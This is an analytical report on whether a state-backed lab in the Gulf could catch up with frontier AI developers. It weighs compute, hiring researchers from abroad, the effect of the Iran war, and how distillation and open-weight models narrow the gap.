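DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund and had fewer than 200 staff in early 2025. In December 2024, its V3 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. V3 averaged 94.1 across four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, and GPT-4o averaged 95.5. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, a month after V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, took ten times as much.

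DeepSeek has stayed close since then. yaroslavvb found that V3 was nearly ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but V4 Pro, from 2026, was 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record for an open-weight model.

Moonshot, also founded in 2023, had about 300 staff in early 2026. Its Kimi K3 model ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, three points behind the leader. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot estimated that it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, thanks to a sparser design, better data and two changes to the architecture. If efficiency across the field triples each year, that gain equals about ten months of progress. One of the architectural changes lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers, and a version of it saved 20 per cent of the training compute in Moonshot's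 tests.

The formula for research effort cannot produce results this good. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December, which corresponds to an effort of 0.76 of the leader's. Suppose Moonshot has a tenth of the leader's compute, which is Epoch AI's rough figure for a compute-poor lab. At σ = 1 with equal weights, it would need

0.76² ÷ 0.1 ≈ 5.8

times the leader's researchers. Even at σ = 2.58 it would need nearly twice as many, and at σ = 0.3 no number would be enough. A company of 300 people does not have them.

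Part of the answer is that the lag is probably longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. With a lag of nine months, Moonshot would still need about twice as many researchers as the leader at σ = 1. Moonshot may also have more than a tenth of the leader's compute, since one of its backers is Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, and few poorly funded laboratories train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Moonshot did. The rest of the explanation must lie outside the company, in published research and in training on stronger models' outputs.

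Epoch AI doubts that talent alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A lab with few chips has some advantages, because it is forced to use compute efficiently and can try riskier designs, since it loses less when a run fails. But the labs with the most chips also employ excellent researchers, and some new methods save more compute in larger runs. Google and OpenAI, which both have many chips, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. This suggests that a lab with little compute is unlikely to take the lead, but it could still be only a few months behind, as DeepSeek and Moonshot are.

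Well-known researchers who leave a large laboratory to found a company start with skill and money but no chips or organisation. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It had ten employees when it raised $1 billion that September, and it had raised about $3 billion in total by spring 2025. The founders planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so outsiders have no model to evaluate.

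Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 people and raised $2 billion that July. Its model Inkling scored lower on the ECI than GPT-5 had by August 2025. K2 Horizon, which came out 16 months after the Abu Dhabi institute's founding, beat Inkling on most measures. So a well-funded team of former OpenAI staff did no better in its first year and a half than a new institute in the Gulf.

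The comparison makes the institute look better than it is, because it trained K2 Horizon on demonstrations from stronger Chinese models. Thinking Machines also lost three co-founders. One left for Meta in October 2025, and two returned to OpenAI three months later. A state that hires famous researchers runs the same risk, because the companies they came from can hire them back.

### Inputs and outcomes side by side

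| Company | People | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Money | Best result and time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 12 founders | about 600,000 | about $26 billion on AI facilities, 2024 to March 2026 | Led one index for four weeks, two years after founding | Grok 4.7 lost to Claude Fable 5.1 on four of seven tests in September |
| Meta | Thousands of engineers before the 2025 hires | about 1 million | $15 billion for the Scale AI deal alone | Third on one index, 15 months after its restart | Muse Wonder scored 44 on the November index |
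| Amazon | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Ergo, best American open-weight model | About six months behind |
| DeepSeek | Under 200 in early 2025 | Undisclosed | Hedge-fund backing | 2.2 months behind with V4 Pro, about three years after founding | V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, scored 33 on the November index |
| Moonshot | About 300 in early 2026 | Undisclosed | Alibaba among its backers | Third on one index, about three years after founding | About three months behind |
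| Thinking Machines | About 30 at launch | Undisclosed | $2 billion in 2025 | Inkling, within about 18 months of launch | Inkling's level dates from 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 10 in September 2024 | Undisclosed | About $3 billion by spring 2025 | No public model to score | Unknown |

The two companies in the table with ample chips and a hired team reached the top three within about two years. Both had at least 200,000 H100-equivalents and recruited people who already knew how to train large models. Meta had money but lacked such people when it built the Llama 4 models. Moonshot and DeepSeek had such people and got to within a few months of the leaders without many chips.

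### How closely a state resembles these companies

A new state-backed lab looks most like xAI in 2023, with a patient owner, a large chip order and a team still to recruit. The obvious difference is location, since most of the people Musk and Zuckerberg wanted already lived in California and could change employers without moving. DeepSeek and Moonshot hire mainly from China's own universities. The Gulf has no comparable pool of researchers, and the Institute of Foundation Models has an office in Silicon Valley to try to recruit from the American one.

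Musk and Zuckerberg each control their company and can act quickly on bad news. Zuckerberg began replacing the leadership of Meta's AI work within about two months of Llama 4's release. A Gulf ruler can commit money just as fast, but a government has more reasons to leave a disappointing lab unchanged. The lab may still produce good Arabic models or bring prestige, and its managers may report to officials who cannot tell a weak training run from a strong one.

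A state has the advantage in funding. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX invested in AI at a rate of about $31 billion a year, more than all the Gulf sovereign funds put into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. The company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months. Spending $31 billion a year would take about 3.4 per cent of the assets of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which could sustain this for several years if it reversed its current efforts to spend less.

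Customers are harder to supply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training on feedback from their users, and that revenue attracts the next round of investment. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chinese developers have still followed closely, but their lower revenue makes it hard for them to pay for a lead.

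Users can download K2 Horizon and run it on their own machines, so the institute may receive neither a fee nor any record of where the model fails. Moonshot publishes its weights too, but it also sells access through its own service and learns from that usage. A Gulf government could require its ministries and state companies to use the national model, though their use would improve its programming less than Cursor's customers improve Grok's. The government could also buy a company like Cursor, as SpaceX did, if American officials allowed the sale.

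## Estimate how much research talent can be hired from abroad

Very few of the people who have trained frontier models live in the Gulf, so a state-backed lab there has to recruit them from other countries. The formula for research effort gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. At σ = 1 with equal weights, tripling a lab's research staff cuts its lag behind the leader by six months. At σ = 0.3, an Abu Dhabi lab with 4 per cent of OpenAI's research compute would gain only about two weeks from the same recruits, because it would not have enough chips for them to use. Recruitment helps most when the state also gives its lab a large share of the country's compute.

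### How analysts count researchers who move

The oldest method is to look up where researchers with papers accepted at a selective conference studied and where they work now. The conference is usually NeurIPS, the leading annual meeting on machine learning. MacroPolo (2019), a Chicago think tank, treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin, which misclassifies anyone born in China who took a first degree in the United States. The method also misses many of the people a state would most want to hire, because leading companies now publish little about their best models. It can also count one person in two places. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) includes every affiliation a researcher lists, so a professor with a part-time post in Abu Dhabi adds to Abu Dhabi's total.

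Professional profiles cover far more people but are a weaker measure of skill. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) tracks about 220 million graduates. It counts people as AI talent if they have at least one skill from a list that includes data science and Apache Hadoop, a data-processing tool that predates chatbots. By this definition, 315,000 AI workers moved to another country in 2025, but few of them could run a large training job. The UAE was close to overtaking Britain as their second most popular destination.

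Visa records count permits, so they omit citizens, permanent residents, and anyone who joins a foreign lab without moving. They also don't measure ability, since both property investors and scientists can get long-term visas.

All three methods give each person the same weight, which is a serious flaw if a few people matter most. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three were in other countries. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. In a headcount, Yang's departure is a loss of 1 per cent, but Moonshot's models are now about three months behind the best closed ones.

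### Where the best researchers come from and work

China trains a growing share of AI researchers. In 2019, researchers of Chinese origin made up 29 per cent of NeurIPS authors and Americans 20 per cent. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which cites data from The Economist, half of the researchers who presented at the 2025 conference began their careers in China.

The United States still employs many top AI researchers, but its lead has shrunk. Sheehan and Zhuang report that American institutions employed 59 per cent of the top authors in the 2019 sample and 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Over the same period, the share of top researchers at American organisations who had graduated from Chinese universities rose from 27 to 38 per cent, according to Sheehan and Zhuang and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers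 in US torn between promise, politics*.

Many Chinese researchers never enter the international job market. The Hoover Institution (2026), an American think tank, could trace the careers of 271 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of these, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent ended up in China. A Gulf recruiter therefore faces two large groups, one in the United States and one in China, and most people in both have chosen to stay.

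### How many move to the Gulf

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the most useful figures. They come from the data company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by their output, such as papers, data and models. Zeki leaves out China. For 2025 it counted 3,430 such people in Saudi Arabia and 3,090 in the UAE, compared with 220,520 in the United States. About two fifths of those in Saudi Arabia (roughly 1,300 people) and a third of those in the UAE (roughly 1,000) have doctorates.

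The report gives net flow (arrivals minus departures) as 2.58 for the UAE and 3.08 for Saudi Arabia. These look like monthly figures, because the chart plots a 12-month rolling average and every value on it is a multiple of 1/12. Multiplying by 12 gives a net gain of 31 people a year for the UAE and 37 for Saudi Arabia.

| Measure, 2025 | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors | 3,090 | 3,430 | 220,520 |
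| Per 100,000 inhabitants | 28 | about 10 | 65 |
| Net gain over the year | 31 | 37 | 312 |
| Net gain as a share of the total | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members | 4.40 | 1.77 | 1.22 |

Relative to its population, the UAE gained AI authors and inventors three times as fast as the United States, but it gained only a tenth as many in total. Not every small, rich country gains them. Singapore, which has almost four times as many per inhabitant as the UAE, had a net loss of 31.

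The last row of the table, which comes from LinkedIn, is much more encouraging. A country with five million members would gain 2,200 people a year at the UAE's rate. Stanford HAI also publishes a second chart of the same measure that gives the UAE 6.52 instead of 4.40, without explaining the difference. LinkedIn counts people who list AI skills or jobs, so most of the arrivals probably apply AI in banks, airlines and ministries. They help a country use AI, but Zeki's figures are a better guide for forecasting frontier models. All of these data predate the war with Iran.

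### How many experienced people a lab needs

DeepSeek provides good evidence on team size because its papers list their authors. The Hoover Institution counted 356 people across seven DeepSeek papers, but only 31 worked on all seven. Moonshot had about 300 staff while developing models of similar quality. A fast follower therefore seems to need around 300 people in total, including about 30 who stay from one model to the next.

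Not all 300 people need experience when they are hired. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in Hoover's 2025 count and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers had adopted the company's methods. DeepSeek developed much of its own talent by giving able young people hard problems. A new lab might manage with about 100 people who have already worked on large models, including the core of 30, and train the rest. A lab that wanted to lead could copy less from others, so it would need more than 100.

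Few such people exist worldwide. If 15 developers each employ about 300, there are about 4,500 in total, and a lab that wanted 100 would need about 2 per cent of them. If only one in ten accepted an offer, the lab would have to approach 1,000 people, more than a fifth of the total. Zeki's broader count finds about 520,000 AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries it ranks, of whom 100 would be only about 0.02 per cent. At the UAE's 2025 net gain, bringing 100 experienced people to Abu Dhabi would take more than three years, even if every arrival were suitable.

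### What the Gulf can offer

Pay is the most obvious way to attract researchers from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. A single employee in California keeps roughly 60 per cent of $350,000 after tax and social contributions. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not tax salaries, so a salary of about $215,000 there would match that take-home pay.

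The tax advantage is smaller for many of the people a state most wants to hire, because the United States taxes its citizens and green-card holders wherever they live and exempts only about the first $130,000 of foreign earnings. Someone who waited years for a green card may also lose it by moving abroad. American labs pay partly in shares, which can be worth far more than the salary if the company succeeds. Humain plans to list on the stock market and could also offer shares, but a university institute cannot.

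Even so, a rich state can afford the wages. Hiring 30 researchers at $30 million a year each, the pay of the most sought-after people in the field, and 270 at $350,000 each would cost about $1 billion a year. In early 2026 SpaceX was investing in AI at about 31 times that rate. A government that has paid for a large data centre could also pay for the team, so the number of people willing to come matters more than the wage bill.

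Compute per researcher could be a better way to attract people, and Meta used it in its hiring drive. If an Abu Dhabi lab of 300 people had the whole 200 MW site, it would have the equivalent of 600 H100 chips per person. That would have exceeded what OpenAI offered at the end of 2025 only if OpenAI had divided half of its compute among more than 1,400 researchers. By 2027, if OpenAI reaches the capacity it expects, that number will be over 7,000. A researcher who joins a lab for its compute needs to know how many chips it will control in two years, and neither Gulf state has promised its lab a fixed share.

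Governments in the region have also made it easier to settle. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, lists long-term visas, wider rules on foreign ownership and residency reforms for families among the UAE's efforts to turn temporary workers into permanent ones. Most residents are foreigners, so newcomers do not have to fit into a society of locals. But a long-term visa seldom leads to citizenship, whereas a green card often does.

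MBZUAI is probably Abu Dhabi's best recruiter. The university, founded in 2019, was one of the few institutions outside China and the United States that Praas and colleagues singled out at NeurIPS 2025. It can offer professorships, students and the freedom to publish, which the leading companies increasingly restrict. These appeal to many excellent researchers. Of the 87 whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions, 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies. The Institute of Foundation Models releases its training data and code, so its staff can take public credit for their work.

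A university also trains people, though slowly. Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council, calls the talent pipeline the region's "binding constraint" and describes deep research capacity as a generational project. MBZUAI's training of 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents will do little to speed up that project, because using agents takes very different skills from designing frontier models.

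### Why many would refuse

The first reason is access to colleagues. A researcher in San Francisco hears informally which ideas are working at other labs. Epoch AI notes that this local exchange probably favours the cluster of compute-rich labs in the Bay Area. A researcher who moves to Abu Dhabi loses that access and has few other employers to turn to if the job disappoints. Moving is also harder for researchers whose partners have careers of their own.

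Politics also matters to some candidates. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies that ban political parties and punish public criticism of their rulers. People from other authoritarian countries may mind less than people who grew up in Paris or California, but researchers who want to speak publicly about the dangers of AI would have reason to hesitate.

Since February 2026, the Iran war has also made moving to the Gulf more dangerous. Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026), an AFP report, says that the war had killed 41 people in the Gulf by late August, and that Iran had fired nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE, most of which the country's defences shot down. Schools there have switched to remote lessons at times. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes an Iranian list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, so AI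 researchers who moved to the Gulf would be working in an industry that Iran has explicitly threatened.

The population figures suggest that foreigners in general have adjusted. Christou (2026), in *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*, reports that by August Dubai had 157,000 more residents than at the start of the year. But those who stayed often had nowhere better to go. A Syrian woman told AFP that she "had no other option" and that the opportunities in Dubai did not exist at home. Experienced AI researchers have many other options, so Dubai's recovery is weak evidence of whether they will come.

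Employers and officials appear to have taken the risk seriously. Semafor's *UAE companies cut back on hiring as uncertainty over Iran war persists* (2026) reports that private-sector hiring in the UAE fell 4 per cent in the second quarter, the first fall in more than four years, while Saudi Arabia continued to add jobs. The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026) reports that the UAE was studying tax and administrative incentives to bring back skilled professionals who had left. There is no published count of how many of them were AI researchers.

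### What tighter American immigration rules change

The United States could drive people towards the Gulf by making it harder to stay. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities. Rules that discouraged even a tenth of them from staying would leave many well-trained people looking for work elsewhere.

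Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. In Zeki's data, the country's net gain fell from an annual rate of about 3,900 at its 2022 peak to 312 in 2025. Immigration rules are one possible cause, but another may be that Chinese laboratories became much better places to work over those years.

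Few of the people who might otherwise have moved to America seem to have gone to the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together gained 68 people in 2025, equal to about 2 per cent of the fall in America's annual gain. Many probably stayed at home. BCG found that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 per cent in 2025, the steepest drop of any group it tracks.

The rules also mostly keep out students and new graduates, whereas a state in a hurry needs established researchers, who tend to stay where they are. Visa delays and accusations of espionage made life harder for Chinese researchers in the United States from 2018 onwards, yet 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed. A Gulf lab could hire many of the students and graduates to fill the 200 junior places in a team of 300, but it would still have to recruit 100 experienced people who are comfortable in their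 current positions.

Chinese labs look like an alternative source, since an untaxed $350,000 is two to three times what DeepSeek pays its junior staff. But US officials might object if an Emirati lab hired a team from one of them, because the UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China.

### Hiring people where they live

The Institute of Foundation Models avoids much of the problem by having offices in Silicon Valley and Paris. Engineers in the Bay Area can join without moving, and can hear the same local gossip as engineers at OpenAI. The Paris office lets the institute hire European researchers and people who cannot get an American visa.

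The arrangement has worked well enough to produce K2 Horizon. When the institute released the models, Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley lab, spoke for the project alongside the institute's founder, Eric Xing. This suggests that the California office did a substantial part of the work. MBZUAI's announcement does not give the number of people in each office.

Offices abroad would bring back the competition for staff that a move to the Gulf would remove. A researcher in Abu Dhabi who wants to leave has to move house, while one in Silicon Valley can join Anthropic within days without moving. The institute would have to match local pay, including shares, and could not offer untaxed salaries there. Tighter American immigration rules would also limit whom it could bring to California.

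It is harder to say whether the UAE itself gains the knowledge. The institute owns the weights, the code and the records of failed experiments, and it publishes so much that a new engineer in Abu Dhabi, or a competitor in Seoul, can study the whole recipe. But the documents don't include the judgement of the people who did the work, many of whom may be in California.

The location also affects who has power over the lab. Researchers in Silicon Valley work under American law, and the US government could restrict what they share with colleagues in Abu Dhabi, as it restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. The UAE would then keep K2 Horizon but might lose part of the team that could build its successor.

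Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance that a UAE-owned lab reaches parity separately from the chance that the UAE could carry on alone. Offices abroad raise the first chance, because where the staff live does not matter under the developer rule, but they raise the second much less.

DeepSeek has accumulated research talent. Its core of 31 people has stayed together through seven papers. Of its authors, 80 have worked or studied in the United States, and most of them now live in China. These 80 are also the most cited people in the company, with an average of 4,108 citations. Anyone can repeat Hoover's count on the author lists of K2-V2, K2 Horizon and whatever the institute releases next. If the same names recur, more of them live in Abu Dhabi each time and some are MBZUAI graduates, the UAE is building its own research base. If the names keep changing and most of them live in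 California, the UAE is hiring researchers without building a lasting base.

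## Estimate how far copying and open models close the gap

A lab short of experienced researchers can use what researchers at other labs have already worked out. The formula for research effort leaves this out, which helps explain why it could not account for Moonshot and DeepSeek. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both labs halve the compute needed to train a given model, the leader still has a tenfold advantage.

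### Inventing better methods

A follower can take the lead only by inventing new methods, but this suits a compute-rich state poorly because it depends on researchers the state lacks. DeepSeek has shown that a lab with few chips can invent new methods, including GRPO, a reinforcement-learning procedure that many other developers have adopted. Epoch AI still expects the labs with the most compute to invent faster.

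*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over a period when frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. It also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Although that is the extreme case, it suggests that much of a good lab's advantage lies in skills and methods that outsiders do not learn by reading its papers.

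### Reproducing the leaders' methods

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a method from the little its inventors have published. Just knowing that a method works is valuable, because other labs will then commit people and chips to it.

Epoch AI's clearest case of copying is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after o1's announcement.

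All these teams already had experts in the subject, who could fill in what the inventors left out. A new lab in the Gulf can copy designs that others have described in full. The Abu Dhabi institute, for example, took the dimensions of three of its K2 Horizon models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Reconstructing an unpublished method from hints would be much harder for a new lab.

Reproducing a method also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also copy, especially from followers who publish. Moonshot had published two of the architectural changes in Kimi K3 as papers with code, so OpenAI could use them as easily as a lab in Abu Dhabi could.

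Economists have measured similar spillovers in other industries. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms in a field raise their R&D by 10 per cent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. If that relationship held for large changes, a tenfold increase in rivals' R&D would raise a firm's value by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, but the figure makes it doubtful that spillovers alone could offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

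*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It uses a regression to predict each new model's capability in a given area from the developer's previous model and the best rival's. Developers improved most where they lagged. But once the regression accounted for the previous model's weakness, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. Diminishing returns would produce larger gains in weak areas without any copying, because the first improvements are easier. The data are observational, so they cannot establish the cause.

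### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Researchers need the stronger model's weights, or unusually full access to it, to get those probabilities. Developers also use the word for training on a model's finished answers, which they can also collect from closed models.

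DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples of R1's output, roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives their scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
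| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but lost more than 22 points on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. A forecast based only on math would greatly overestimate how well distillation works.

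Broader evidence suggests a more modest reduction in training. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the ones they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The small models do worse on tasks that rely on recalling facts.

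*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), from the Swiss Apertus project, reports that distillation let the project pre-train small models with two to ten times less compute than comparable projects. Running the teacher took 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, shared across three students. If the project had trained only the 1.5-billion-parameter student, running the teacher and training the student would have taken 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 1.7 × 10^22 that the similar EuroLLM-1.7B needed without a teacher. Training the teacher had already taken 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Distillation therefore saves the most compute for a lab that can use a teacher someone else has trained.

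Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gap equals about 25 months of progress, and a threefold saving would recover about 12 months. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, since leaders have no stronger model to distill. But distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers target and worse elsewhere. They still need large-scale reinforcement learning to become good at reasoning, which requires engineers who can build the practice tasks and the graders.

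### How far behind the open models are

A state-backed lab would naturally train on the outputs of the best open-weight models or start from their weights, so how far those models trail the frontier largely determines how far the lab does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measure this lag in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a wider suite of benchmarks. The table compares their 2026 figures with those of other analysts.

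| Measured by | Tests | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, January to May | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
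| Barry | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Best available | 8 to 10 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice, with lags of 2.2 and 8 months, so the choice of tests can matter more than the choice of model. Benchmarks also tend to overstate the abilities of open models. SemiAnalysis analysts still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their own tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which AI models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

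The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, a generous test that gives an average lag of four months. If the open model must score higher, the average rises to six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 ECI points by the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months.

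Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven. Barry published in October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the model level with a closed model from June on simulated network attacks, a lag of four to five months. A lag also grows every day until the next open release, as Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show.

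Whether the lag is widening depends on where the trend starts. yaroslavvb's figures show it shrinking since DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest at DeepSeek R1, one month later, and has grown since. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from 2023 to October 2025 and at four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag narrowed from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months by July 2026, and has stayed about the same since.

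SemiAnalysis offers a way to reconcile these findings. Closed labs jump ahead when they find a new kind of training, such as reasoning, and open models then catch up. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models and about five to six months for the models that began the current period of AI agents. The lag keeps growing and shrinking, but a forecaster can reasonably assume it is four to eight months on an average date.

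The gap can change quickly. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) put the model at 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind the leader. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in between, so better closed models account for only part of the change.

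### What a compute-rich state can gain

Epoch AI studied labs with good researchers and few chips. A state with many chips and few researchers has the opposite problem. Copying helps make up for its shortage of researchers, because its staff do not have to work out the methods and demonstrations it takes from elsewhere. Copying also avoids much of the cost of experiments.

The quickest course is to download an open-weight model and train it further. Two Chinese developers have recently improved their own models in this way. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further post-trained version of K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 kept the base model of GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training". A state with plenty of chips could, in principle, do the same to either company's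 model:

lag of the new model = lag of the base model + time spent improving it − frontier progress gained

By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights followed 100 days later. Moonshot must therefore have gained 95 + 100 − 64 = 131 days of frontier progress in that time. A state lab that started from K3 the day its weights were released and worked half as productively would have been about 130 days behind by the end of those 100 days. If it had made no progress, it would have been 195 days behind.

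Four months is far shorter than the 22 months that the formula for research effort gives for a lab with three times the leader's compute, a tenth of its researchers and σ = 0.3. Copying therefore makes a weak research team much less of a handicap for a follower. But assuming half of Moonshot's productivity may be optimistic, because Moonshot built K3, knew its faults and could start work before anyone else had the weights.

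Under the developer rule, the improved model would still count as Moonshot's. To meet the parity or fast-follower test, a state has to do its own pre-training and use open models only as teachers, as the Abu Dhabi institute did with K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon gained only part of the ability of Kimi K3, one of its teachers. It was about a year behind at release, while Kimi K3 had been about three months behind in July.

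Extra chips would not have made the demonstrations much better. Moonshot has not disclosed how many parameters K3 uses per token, but an outside estimate is 50 billion. At two operations per parameter, generating all 330 billion tokens of K2 Horizon's demonstrations would have taken about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the flagship. A state could easily supply that much, and its surplus compute is more useful for a larger pre-training run and for reinforcement learning, which can make the model better than its teacher.

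The best open models are also Chinese, which is awkward for a government that has promised Washington to cut its AI ties with China. If American officials objected to Chinese base or teacher models, a Gulf lab could switch to Amazon's Ergo. The switch would set the lab back almost three months, by Raschka's December figures.

### Why following is easier than leading

A follower aims for a level of capability that someone has already shown to be possible, and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods alone. Advances at the frontier came mainly from more compute. Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more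 valuable tasks possible.

To take the lead from Kimi K3's starting point, a lab would have needed more than 195 days of frontier progress in 100 days. Moonshot made 131 days of progress in that time. Copying cannot make up the difference, because there is no model ahead of the frontier to copy.

A state could still try to overtake by training a larger model with slightly old methods. If efficiency triples each year, methods that are six months old need about 1.7 times as much training compute to give the same result. A state may have enough compute for this, because final runs use only a small part of a leading developer's compute. Suppose OpenAI has 10 GW in 2027 and uses half of it for R&D and a tenth of that half for final runs, the same share as in 2024. Its final runs would then use about 0.5 GW, and a state with six-month-old methods would need about 0.85 GW to match them all.

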